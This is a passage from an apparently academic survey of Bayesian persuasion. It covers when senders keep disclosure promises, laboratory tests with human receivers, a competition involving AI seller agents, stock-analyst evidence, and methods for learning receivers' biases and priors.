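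The same reasoning limits the stock adviser in the 10 per cent market. Repetition alone can earn her at most 0.495, by a new calculation. She gets this by saying nothing when one stock is moderate and the other high, and recommending the better stock otherwise. The investor guesses when she is silent. He gets 1.485, more than the 1.35 he would get if she could commit to a rule.

Best and Quigley suggest a remedy that needs only a coin and a cup. The seller shakes the coin under the cup and looks at it in private. If she has a bad item, she recommends it on heads and not on tails. After the customer has decided, he lifts the cup and records how the coin landed, along with the item's quality. He couldn't predict her recommendation, but everyone can check afterwards whether she followed the rule, so customers punish her only for real breaches. She now sells two thirds of the time. The coin must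 stay hidden until the customer decides, because a customer who saw heads in advance would ignore her recommendation.

When one stock is moderate and the other high, our adviser would need to randomize, for example by rolling a die. She could name the high stock on a six and the moderate one on any other number. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) studies rules that never require a sender to send a signal she likes less than silence. Naming the high stock violates this condition because it earns her nothing, whereas if she stays silent, the investor guesses and picks the moderate stock half the time. She can therefore further reduce her temptation to break the rule by saying nothing on a five or a six and naming the moderate stock otherwise. The investor still ends up with the moderate stock in five such cases out of six.

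| With one moderate and one high stock, she | Adviser | Investor | Gain from cheating once | Weight she must put on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says nothing | 0.495 | 1.485 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Names the high stock on a six | 0.63 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Says nothing on a five or a six | 0.63 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

The last column gives the smallest discount factor at which she keeps her word, if clients ignore her for ever after one breach.

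### What a public count can enforce

Clients may see only how often an adviser sends each message, not the state that led her to send it. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask which disclosure rules she would keep if she had to send each message as often as announced. If her payoff does not depend on the state, she would keep any of them. For example, suppose a forecaster earns a fee for each umbrella hired, and a customer hires one whenever she says "rain". If she must say "rain" on exactly 40 days in 100, she gets 40 hires whichever days she picks, so she has no reason to replace the wet days her rule selects with dry ones.

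A used-car dealer may gain by breaking her announced rule even if buyers can count how many cars she passes. Suppose that 30 per cent of cars are good, buyers want at least even odds of getting a good one, and the dealer promises to pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, or 60 cars in every hundred. She earns 2 from any sale, but an unsold good car is worth 1 to her and an unsold bad one nothing. She does better by failing the 30 good cars and passing 60 bad ones, because she still passes 60 cars but keeps the good ones. Buyers foresee this, so no car sells. A school with the same odds would keep the same promise if it earned 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one, because swapping them would lower its earnings.

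Counting recommendations doesn't help the stock adviser either, because she recommends each stock half the time whether she follows her rule or always names the moderate stock.

In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers required American brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their ratings. Best and Quigley report that "buy" ratings fell from 60 per cent of the total to 51 per cent almost at once and to 42 per cent by the following year, while prices came to respond more strongly to them. They explain this with a model in which a broker advises many clients at once and doesn't mind which of them buy. Publishing the total can keep her to a quota of "buy" ratings. She gives these to every client with a good portfolio and hands out the rest at random. If a third of the portfolios are good value, clients follow her ratings as long as the quota is no more than two thirds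 of all ratings.

The figures fit this account but don't establish it. The rule came in at about the same time as the Global Settlement, an agreement between regulators and large investment banks over biased research. Best and Quigley point out that real brokers do care which clients buy, that publishing the totals could also have led to a worse equilibrium, and that clients may not have gained even if brokers did.

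When customers come one after another, an impatient seller with a budget of "buy" messages would use them all on the first customers, who would therefore ignore them. Jain (2026) shows in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* that a budget can work if both parties are very patient, even when the sender never sees what the receiver does. In the prosecutor example, the judge would accept 60 "guilty" reports in each block of 100 cases and treat any further ones as "innocent". The prosecutor cannot win more than 60 convictions per block, so he has no reason to misreport. A sender whose payoff does not depend on the state can get as close as she likes to her commitment payoff.

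The scheme relies on a receiver who tolerates small losses. Towards the end of a block, the judge may have to acquit someone she thinks is probably guilty to stay within the budget, which a strictly myopic receiver would not do. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, whose results Jain discusses, require exact best responses after every history. They find that such a sender then gains nothing from repetition without feedback.

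### Records of how the advice turned out

Reviews are more informative than counts, but they contain errors. An honest seller sometimes gets a bad review, and customers have to punish her for it because they can't tell a mistaken review from a lie. In Best and Quigley's example, her average payoff falls from 0.33 to 0.30 when reviews are right 90 per cent of the time, and to 0.22 when they are right 75 per cent of the time.

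A website can keep a seller to her announced rule by publishing less about her record. It rates her "good" for a long run of sales, then counts her bad reviews. If there are too many, it rates her "bad" for a fixed period, during which customers ignore her. Over a long run the errors in the reviews average out, so a seller who follows her rule almost always passes. A seller with few bad reviews so far can tell some extra lies and still pass, and customers who knew she was in that position would stop believing her. Because they see only her current rating, and not the reviews or the date of the next count, they judge her by her average behaviour.

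With a suitable pass mark, the seller can get arbitrarily close to her commitment payoff. The pass mark also determines who benefits. A strict one makes her nearly honest, while a lenient one lets her recommend almost half of her bad goods and leaves customers with almost no benefit. If reviews were already accurate, the seller would gain from such a site and customers could lose.

A seller who keeps to her announced rule can still lose buyers' trust. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, considers buyers who suspect that the seller's signals mean nothing. They compare how well the rule and the suspicion explain past results, and stop listening if the evidence for the suspicion passes a threshold. They then also stop buying, so they never learn that their suspicion was wrong. Suppose that 30 per cent of products are good and the seller uses the prosecutor's rule. Half of the purchases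 she recommends turn out badly, compared with 70 per cent if her signals were noise. Each bad purchase therefore multiplies the likelihood of noise relative to the rule by 1.4, and each good one multiplies it by 0.6.

Full disclosure never raises this suspicion, and Ko proves that a patient seller can do better with it when buyers switch easily. In a new calculation for the example, full disclosure beats the one-shot rule for a very patient seller if buyers give up at a ratio below about 1.4, and does worse if they give up only at 2 or more. The danger arises only when the action the sender wants reveals the state and the alternative does not. A visitor who rents an umbrella gets the same payoff in any weather, so if he judged only by payoffs, the forecaster would never lose his trust by using her best rule.

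### Keeping the promise only some of the time

Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a head of state who wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the economy is bad, and a small one in between. A large investment is worth 2 to the head of state, and a small one is worth 1. With some probability, the bank withstands her pressure and issues the report as designed. Otherwise, she chooses the report's contents.

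| Chance that the bank is independent | Best report | Average investment | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right three quarters of the time | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | Fully revealing | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Less than 2/3 | No information | 1 | 1/4 |

When credibility is two thirds, she must make the official report completely honest to offset her own interference, and the firm gains from the weaker bank. If the bank is any weaker, even an honest report cannot make the firm 75 per cent sure, and her payoff drops suddenly. Lipnowski and colleagues show that whenever the sender can benefit from persuasion, such collapses can occur at some prior and some level of credibility, but that a slight departure from perfect credibility causes one only in knife-edge cases.

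The prosecutor keeps all 60 convictions as long as his investigators are independent at least 4/7 of the time, because he can make their official procedure stricter to compensate. Below 4/7, he gets none. The stock adviser in the 10 per cent market needs much less independence. If an independent colleague handles one case in six at random and always names the stock with the higher short-term return, the adviser can recommend whichever stock she likes in the rest. The investor, who doesn't know which of them is giving the advice, follows it, and the adviser gets her full 0.63.

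### Checks an outsider could make

An auditor who knows the payoffs can first check whether the adviser would ever want to break her rule. If the odds are equal, she wouldn't, so the auditor only needs to confirm that they are.

In the 10 per cent market the auditor has to look at results. The simplest check uses only public share prices and compares the average short-term returns of the recommended stock and the other stock. These are equal if the adviser follows the rule, but if she always names the moderate stock, the recommended stock's average return is lower by about 0.14. Returns vary so much that the auditor would need about 180 recommendations for this difference to reach two standard errors.

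Checking only the cases that tempt her is quicker. Suppose she has promised to name the high stock a sixth of the time when the other is moderate. If she keeps that promise, she has less than a 5 per cent chance of never naming it in 17 such cases, which take about 42 recommendations to arise. If she has instead promised to stay silent in a third of them, eight cases are enough, or about 20 recommendations. If she also publishes each roll of the die afterwards, a single case can expose her. Real stocks are harder to sort into types by their returns, and an adviser who cheats only occasionally takes longer to catch.

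Someone other than the adviser has to keep the record, and it must include every recommendation. Otherwise she could publish only the cases in which she kept her word.

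## Whether receivers follow, and how to adjust when they do not

An adviser who keeps to her rule still needs the investor to respond as the theory predicts. He has to work out a posterior from the announced rule, and because her best scheme often leaves him indifferent, he also has to break the tie in her favour. Laboratory experiments have tested both assumptions.

### What people do with a signal

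Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, recreated Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem with students at New York University. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the guess is red. Before the draw, the sender chooses how often each colour will produce the message "red" or "blue". In theory, she should always send "red" when the ball is red and send it half the time when the ball is blue. A receiver who sees "red" should then think the ball is equally likely to be red or blue, and if receivers always follow the message, they guess red two thirds of the time.

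In the simplest version, 70 students played 25 rounds and changed partners after each one. Over the last ten rounds, receivers guessed red 57 per cent of the time when the correct posterior probability of red was above one half, and 11 per cent of the time when it was below. A perfect Bayesian would have guessed red every time in the first case and never in the second. Some students guessed blue even when the message made it almost certain that the ball was red.

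Almost nine in ten receivers seemed to have a personal cutoff that accounted for more than 80 per cent of their guesses. But only a quarter had a cutoff within five percentage points of a Bayesian's. Some wanted much stronger evidence before they would guess red, and others guessed red on too little.

The wording of the message also affected receivers' guesses. When the posterior was at least one half, they guessed red 62 per cent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 per cent of the time if it was "blue". Wording would not affect a perfect Bayesian, but a forecaster with real visitors should use the word "rain" to signal rain.

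Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, made the task easier. Her senders put two red cards and three blue ones into red or blue envelopes, one card in each. The computer picked an envelope, and the receiver guessed the colour of the card inside, knowing how the sender had filled them all. The theory predicted receivers' behaviour correctly in 91 per cent of rounds.

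The exception was ties, when red and blue were equally likely. Receivers then guessed red about 60 per cent of the time, according to Lu (2017), in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory"*. Fréchette and colleagues put the figure at around 50 per cent and report a similar one for an experiment by Au and Li, whose senders chose posteriors directly. Receivers in that experiment did not need Bayes' rule, so poor arithmetic cannot explain why about half of them did not make the guess the sender wanted. Their guesses were not mistakes, since both colours were equally likely to be right.

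Resentment may also keep receivers from following. Lu cites Nguyen's remark that some receivers may have tried to punish senders who chose less informative rules. *Lost in Persuasion*, by Eliaz and Eilat, models such receivers in two ways. In one version, a receiver is more likely to disregard a less accurate signal. In the other, inaccuracy turns his preferences against the sender. Full disclosure can be the sender's best choice in one version but never in the other. In both, she can no longer assume that recommendations alone are enough, because merging two signals into one changes how manipulated the receiver feels.

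### Senders who do not use their commitment

In their main experiment with 384 students, Fréchette and colleagues varied how firmly the announced rule bound the sender by having the rule determine the message with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent. Otherwise, the sender saw the ball and could choose the message again. In half the treatments she could say anything, and in the other half she could only name the true colour or say nothing.

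Commitment should increase the information passed on by a sender who can lie and reduce it for a sender who cannot. A sender who can lie needs commitment to be believed. Without commitment, a sender who cannot lie ends up revealing everything, because receivers take silence as a bad sign. With commitment, she can promise to stay silent about every red ball and half the blue ones, which makes her silence persuasive. The table measures information by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make. The correlation is 0 if he learns nothing useful and 1 if he always learns the colour.

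| Chance that the announced rule applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender may say anything, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender may say anything, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Truth or silence only, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Truth or silence only, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Both effects appear, but they are smaller than predicted. Senders who could lie and had 80 per cent commitment announced rules with a score of 0.43, but their score fell to 0.02 when they could choose again. Receivers anticipated this, and responded to the announced rule when it was binding but largely ignored it when it applied only a fifth of the time.

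With full commitment, senders should convey the same amount of information whether or not they can lie, but those who could not lie conveyed far more. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which a sender designs her announced rule as if it did not bind her. At 80 per cent commitment, about 30 per cent of strategies fit this description. Senders who could lie announced that they would say "red" whatever the ball's colour, which persuades nobody, while those who could not lie announced rules that revealed the colour. Receivers' mistakes cannot directly explain the gap, because the measure of information assumes a perfectly Bayesian receiver.

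Senders improve with practice. When Nguyen gave them six strategies and 16 paid rounds, they seemed to choose at random. In her main sessions, they had four strategies, 80 paid rounds and a running record of what each strategy had earned. The share choosing the best strategy rose from about a third to roughly 70 per cent. According to Lu, about half the senders settled on the best strategy, a quarter settled on another and a quarter never settled.

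### Selling to a pool of AI agents and people

Galat and Rizoiu's *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) tested repeated advice in GLEE, a public competition where software agents play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against a shared pool of other agents and humans. In the persuasion game, a seller advises a buyer on 20 units, one per round. Each unit costs c and is good with probability p. A good unit is worth v to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing.

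Suppose the seller recommends every good unit and a fraction q of the bad ones. The buyer gains v − c on each good unit and loses c on each bad one, so following her recommendations pays if p(v − c) ≥ (1 − p)qc, or

q ≤ [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (v/c − 1).

If the right-hand side is at least 1, he should obey even a seller who recommends everything. This happens exactly when pv ≥ c, so he would also buy every unit without any advice. The seller then gains nothing from strategic disclosure and only has to avoid telling him which units are bad.

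Galat and Rizoiu's four test agents chose q at random for each game from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The analysis plan and stopping time were fixed before anyone saw the sellers' results. The main tests included 6,425 of the 7,391 assigned games.

In markets where it was rational for buyers to follow the seller's recommendations, recommending every unit raised sales to 80.7 per cent of units, from 61.3 per cent with an honest seller. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is 14.7 to 24.1 points, based on 341 games with a seller who recommended everything and 337 with an honest one. The gain is about half what it would have been with Bayesian buyers, who would have bought every unit.

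Where following the recommendation was not rational, recommending everything cut sales by 6.7 points. The theory correctly predicts a drop but not its size, because a Bayesian buyer who knew the seller's rule would have stopped buying altogether. These buyers did not know the rule because the sellers had not publicly committed to one, so buyers had to judge sellers by how earlier purchases had turned out.

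Buyers learned quickly. Across all markets, those facing a seller who recommended everything bought 78 per cent of the time in the first round but 46 per cent by the sixth, the same rate as for an honest seller. Persuasive rhetoric led to slightly fewer sales than a standard template, though the difference could be due to chance.

Because the rules were assigned to games at random, the experiment is good evidence of how they affected sales in that pool during that week. It cannot distinguish people from AI agents, and it is weak evidence about buyers outside a competition. The analysis also does not account for opponents who met the test agents repeatedly. Buyers who play 20 rounds may not be myopic either, since they could refuse a unit now to discipline the seller.

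### Stock analysts and their two audiences

Real investors do get pooled recommendations. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, cite earlier research reporting that stock analysts at brokerages often publish overly optimistic ratings to generate trades from small investors. They propose that an analyst publicly says "buy" for both very good and rather poor stocks, then privately tells favoured fund managers which are which.

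Nobody recorded these conversations, so the evidence is indirect. Hirshleifer and colleagues looked for cases where an analyst rated a stock positively while fund managers connected to the analyst sold the stock. Managers who did this more often were more likely to vote for the analyst in star-analyst competitions, apparently in return for the information. Among positively rated stocks, those the voting managers bought also did better than those they sold.

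This resembles partial disclosure because one label covers stocks of different quality, and receivers who see only the label trade on less information. It does not test the theory, since the analysts announced no rule and the study does not establish what small investors believed or whether following the ratings was rational for them. The case also involves a second audience, whose private information is valuable because the public rating is vague.

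In *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, Mensch (2026) describes field research on the subject as sparse and offers a test for choice data. The researcher needs to know the prior, the receiver's payoffs and how often the receiver takes each action in each state. She needs no information about the sender's preferences, and the sender may even be hidden.

The first part of the test is to compute the receiver's average belief when he takes each action and check that the action is a best choice at that belief. The second is to look for another set of posteriors that would produce the same actions with the same frequency in each state, but would sometimes leave the receiver at his prior. If such a set exists, no sender who gains from persuasion could have designed the original scheme. She would do equally well with the new set, and could do better still by dropping the part that leaves the receiver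 at his prior, since that part is no better for her than saying nothing.

We can apply this test to a prosecutor facing a judge whose prior belief in guilt is 0.3 and whose cutoff for convicting is 0.5. Suppose that, in the data, she convicts at a belief of 0.5 and acquits at 0.1. He could replace the belief of 0.1 with a belief of 0 two thirds of the time and 0.3 one third of the time. She would acquit at both, and 0.3 is her prior, so his scheme fails the test.

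With several menus of actions, the choice frequencies need only match on average across the menus. Mensch also has a stricter version of the test for a sender who cares only about the action. A prosecutor whose posteriors are 0 and 0.6 would fail it, because he could get the same number of convictions with a posterior of 0.5 and have evidence left over. But the test assumes that the judge convicts when she is indifferent. If she often acquits instead, aiming for 0.6 may be wise.

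### Leaving a margin

The prosecutor's best scheme produces 60 "guilty" reports in 100 cases, each leaving the judge with a 0.5 belief that the defendant is guilty. If only half of judges convict at that belief, he gets 30 convictions, the same as from full disclosure. He can raise the belief above 0.5 by reporting fewer innocent defendants as guilty. Since he reports all 30 guilty defendants as guilty, a target belief of t allows 30/t "guilty" reports.

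If the prosecutor aims at 0.6, he gets 50 reports. To beat the 30 convictions he gets at 0.5, he then needs more than 60 per cent of judges to convict. If 70 per cent do, he gets 35 convictions, and the number of reports that don't lead to one falls from 30 to 15. The last two columns of this table use made-up conviction rates to illustrate the trade-off.

| Target belief | "Guilty" reports in 100 cases | Conviction rate needed for 30 convictions | Example of a conviction rate | Convictions |
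|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 50% | 50% | 30 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 55% | 70% | 38 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 60% | 80% | 40 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 75% | 90% | 36 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 30 |

The required rate always equals the target belief, so if judges convicted with a probability equal to their belief, the prosecutor would get 30 convictions whatever he did. He gains from partial disclosure only if, at some belief, the conviction rate is higher than the belief itself. To find the best target, he can plot the conviction rate against the judge's belief and draw a straight line from the origin to each point on the curve. The steepest line marks the best target, provided that judges never convict at a belief of 0. This is the concave envelope method again, applied to judges' actual conviction rates instead of the sharp step.

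Nguyen's design contains such a margin. A sender who puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes gets a red envelope 80 per cent of the time, with even odds that the card inside is red. If she includes only one blue card, she gets a red envelope 60 per cent of the time, with odds of two to one that the card is red. If receivers always guess red at two to one, including only one blue card is better for her unless they also guess red at least 75 per cent of the time at even odds. At even odds, receivers guessed red only 50 or 60 per cent of the time.

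Fréchette and colleagues estimated how their own receivers responded to each posterior. Against those receivers, the sender's best rule is to say "red" for about 37 per cent of blue balls, instead of the 50 per cent in the theory, so that a receiver who hears "red" is 57 per cent sure the ball is red instead of 50 per cent. Galat and Rizoiu found similar evidence in the competition. In a non-randomised comparison of markets, recommending everything seemed to raise sales where buyers had a strong reason to follow the recommendation, and to reduce them where the reason was only modest.

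In the market where 10 per cent of stocks are low, the stock adviser's best rule leaves the investor indifferent and gives the adviser a payoff of 0.63. To raise the recommended stock's expected short-term return by a margin L, she must recommend the high stock over the moderate one more often. A new calculation gives her payoff as 0.63 − L/2. A margin of 0.03 lowers her payoff by only 0.015, and it protects her if she overestimates the share of low stocks by one percentage point, the error that cut her payoff to 0.28 earlier.

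### Receivers who give evidence too little weight

A margin protects the sender against all kinds of errors, but she can do better if she knows what kind to expect. The underreacting receiver of Pan and colleagues acts on the belief (1 − α)μ₀ + αν, where ν is the correct posterior and α lies between 0 and 1. If he needs a belief of c before he will act, the sender must produce a correct posterior of

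ν = μ₀ + (c − μ₀)/α.

With a prior of 0.3 and a cutoff of 0.5, a judge with α = 0.8 convicts only if the evidence justifies a belief in guilt of at least 0.55, so the prosecutor's convictions fall from 60 to about 55 in 100 cases. With α = 0.5, the evidence must justify a belief of at least 0.7, and convictions fall to about 43. If α is below about 0.29, even proof of guilt doesn't raise the judge's belief to the cutoff.

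An investor who underreacts to the stock adviser still buys the recommended stock. Before any advice, the two stocks look equally good to him, so moving only part of the way towards the correct posterior shrinks the recommended stock's lead but does not eliminate it. The judge, by contrast, begins with a firm preference for acquittal, which weak evidence cannot overcome.

A sender who does not know α can learn it from the receiver's actions. If the prosecutor's evidence is slightly stronger than necessary, he loses a few convictions, but if it is slightly too weak, the judge acquits everyone. Pan and colleagues therefore have the prosecutor start with the strongest evidence and weaken it in steps, rather than test values halfway between those he has not ruled out. When the judge refuses to convict, he returns to the last value that worked and continues with much smaller steps.

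Suppose the judge's true α is 0.8. The prosecutor starts from α = 0.29, which calls for full disclosure.

1. He raises his estimate by 1/2, to 0.79, and aims at a belief of 0.554. The judge convicts. Another step of 1/2 would take him past 1, the highest possible value.
2. He squares the step to get 1/4, which would again take him past 1.
3. He squares it again to get 1/16, raises his estimate to 0.85 and aims at 0.536. The judge acquits.

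He now knows, at the cost of one failure, that her cutoff lies between 0.536 and 0.554. His next step is 1/256.

Pan and colleagues measure the method by its regret, the total expected loss compared with a sender who knew α from the start. Over T rounds, regret grows in proportion to log log T, and they prove that no method can make it grow more slowly. If the sender tests halfway values instead, regret grows in proportion to log T. The method works with any finite number of states and actions. It assumes that the sender knows the prior and both parties' payoffs, and that α never changes. A receiver who sometimes errs at random, as many did in the laboratory, could lead it to a wrong estimate of α, because it permanently rules out a range of values after a single refusal.

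### Receivers who believe what they would like to be true

Other receivers lean towards good news. In *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022), the receiver enjoys anticipating a high payoff but loses utility as his beliefs move away from the correct ones. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) divided by ρ, which measures his wishfulness.

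If he plans to take action a, the belief that best balances the two gives each state a weight proportional to μ(θ)e^(ρ r(θ, a)), where μ is the correct posterior. Substituting this back in shows that he chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ μ(θ) e^(ρ r(θ, a)).

The exponential gives large payoffs too much weight. With two actions, the receiver therefore leans towards the one with both the highest possible payoff and the greater spread of payoffs.

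Wishful thinking makes it harder to persuade the resort visitor to be cautious. Going without an umbrella can give him his best payoff, 0 on a dry day, but also his worst. When ρ is 1, he hires an umbrella only if the probability of rain is at least 73 per cent, instead of 50, so the forecaster's hires fall from 40 to 27 in 100 days. A broker selling a risky share benefits from the same bias. If the share wins or loses one unit, an investor who updates correctly buys when the chance of winning is at least 50 per cent, whereas a wishful one with ρ = 1 buys at 27 per cent. With a prior chance of winning of 20 per cent, the broker can sell to the wishful investor 74 per cent of the time, instead of 40.

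Augias and Barreto suggest that their model may explain why information campaigns often fail to get people to invest in preventive health care, and why some financial advisers seek out over-optimistic clients. They assume the sender knows how wishful the receiver is, so she can use the model to adjust her scheme but not to measure ρ.

Two rules earn Dughmi and Xu's adviser the same amount, but a wishful investor may ignore her advice under one of them. Under the coin-tossing rule, the stock she does not recommend is more likely to be either low or high than the one she does. This riskier stock appeals to a wishful investor, and by a new calculation he buys it whenever ρ is above about 0.18. Under the rule that ranks moderate stocks first, then high, then low, he always follows her advice, because both stocks are equally likely to be high but the recommended one is more likely to be moderate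 and less likely to be low. Anyone who prefers more money to less would choose it, whatever his attitude to risk.

### Receivers with information of their own

A receiver may also disobey because he has seen something the sender has not. Suppose the judge gets a private hint about each defendant that is right 60 per cent of the time. If the prosecutor's report leaves her belief in guilt at 0.5, a hint of guilt raises it to 0.6 and a hint of innocence lowers it to 0.4. She therefore convicts half the time, like the receivers in the laboratory. If his report raises her belief to 0.6 instead, she convicts whichever hint she gets, because a hint of innocence lowers her belief only to 0.5, which is still enough to convict. This raises his convictions from 30 to 50.

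That calculation requires the sender to know how informative the receiver's private signals are. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, the sender knows only how many different private signals there can be. She varies the receiver's belief along a line between two extremes and records how often he takes each action in each state. Each private signal produces a jump in these frequencies. In the judge's case, as the evidence grows stronger, the conviction rate for guilty defendants jumps from 0 to 60 per cent at a belief of 0.4 and to 100 per cent at 0.6. The position of each jump shows how much evidence is needed to offset a private signal, and its size shows how common that signal is.

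After this period of exploration, the sender settles on one scheme that is robust to the remaining errors. Her regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers a Bayesian receiver with two actions who is never indifferent between them once he knows the state. His source must stay the same throughout, and its signals must be independent of the sender's given the state. The sender must also know in advance that no group of beliefs leading to the same behaviour is too small to find. Even then, computing the final scheme can take exponential time.

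### When nobody has told the sender the odds

So far the sender has known the prior. In *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021) consider a platform that recommends videos from a new channel to a stream of myopic users. At first neither side knows how often the channel's videos are good, but the platform sees each video's quality before recommending it.

The method keeps a list of the priors still plausible given the record so far. In each round, it picks the best scheme for the sender among those that receivers should obey under every prior on the list. At the start, this may mean disclosing almost everything. As the record grows, the list shrinks and the sender can withhold more.

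The prosecutor could also allow for uncertainty about how many defendants are guilty. After about 320 cases, of which 30 per cent were guilty, a standard 95 per cent interval puts the true rate between 25 and 35 per cent. To be safe, he must plan for 25 per cent, which means he can report only one in three innocent defendants as guilty, instead of three in seven. If the true rate is 30 per cent, he gets 53 convictions in 100 cases instead of 60.

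Zu and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, there is a high probability that receivers should follow every recommendation in every round. The sender's regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T log T), and no method can make it grow more slowly than √T. This is consistent with Dughmi and Xu's finding that no fixed number of samples is enough for every prior, because the regularity conditions exclude the worst cases.

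In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, the receiver knows the prior and the sender does not. The sender cannot observe past states, but she can put bounds on the prior by looking at how people with the same preferences as the receiver acted on information unknown to her. Suppose judges who convict when guilt is at least 50 per cent likely have convicted 20 per cent of defendants. At least half of the convicted defendants and at most half of the acquitted ones must have been guilty, so the share of guilty defendants is between 10 and 60 per cent.

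The three learning guarantees differ greatly in how fast the sender's losses can build up. The last column compares the bounds for 10,000 and 1,000,000 rounds.

| What the sender has to learn | Bound on total loss over T rounds | Growth when T rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the receiver reacts to evidence | log log T | 1.2 times |
| The prior | √(T log T) | 12 times |
| The receiver's private source | T^(3/4), apart from logarithms | 32 times |

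In each case the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but only if what the sender is learning stays the same. It changed during the competition, where Galat and Rizoiu found that the rate at which the same bargaining opponents accepted nearly equal offers fell from 45 to 33 per cent in 18 hours. Their bargaining agent predicted responses best when it halved the weight of each observation every four hours.
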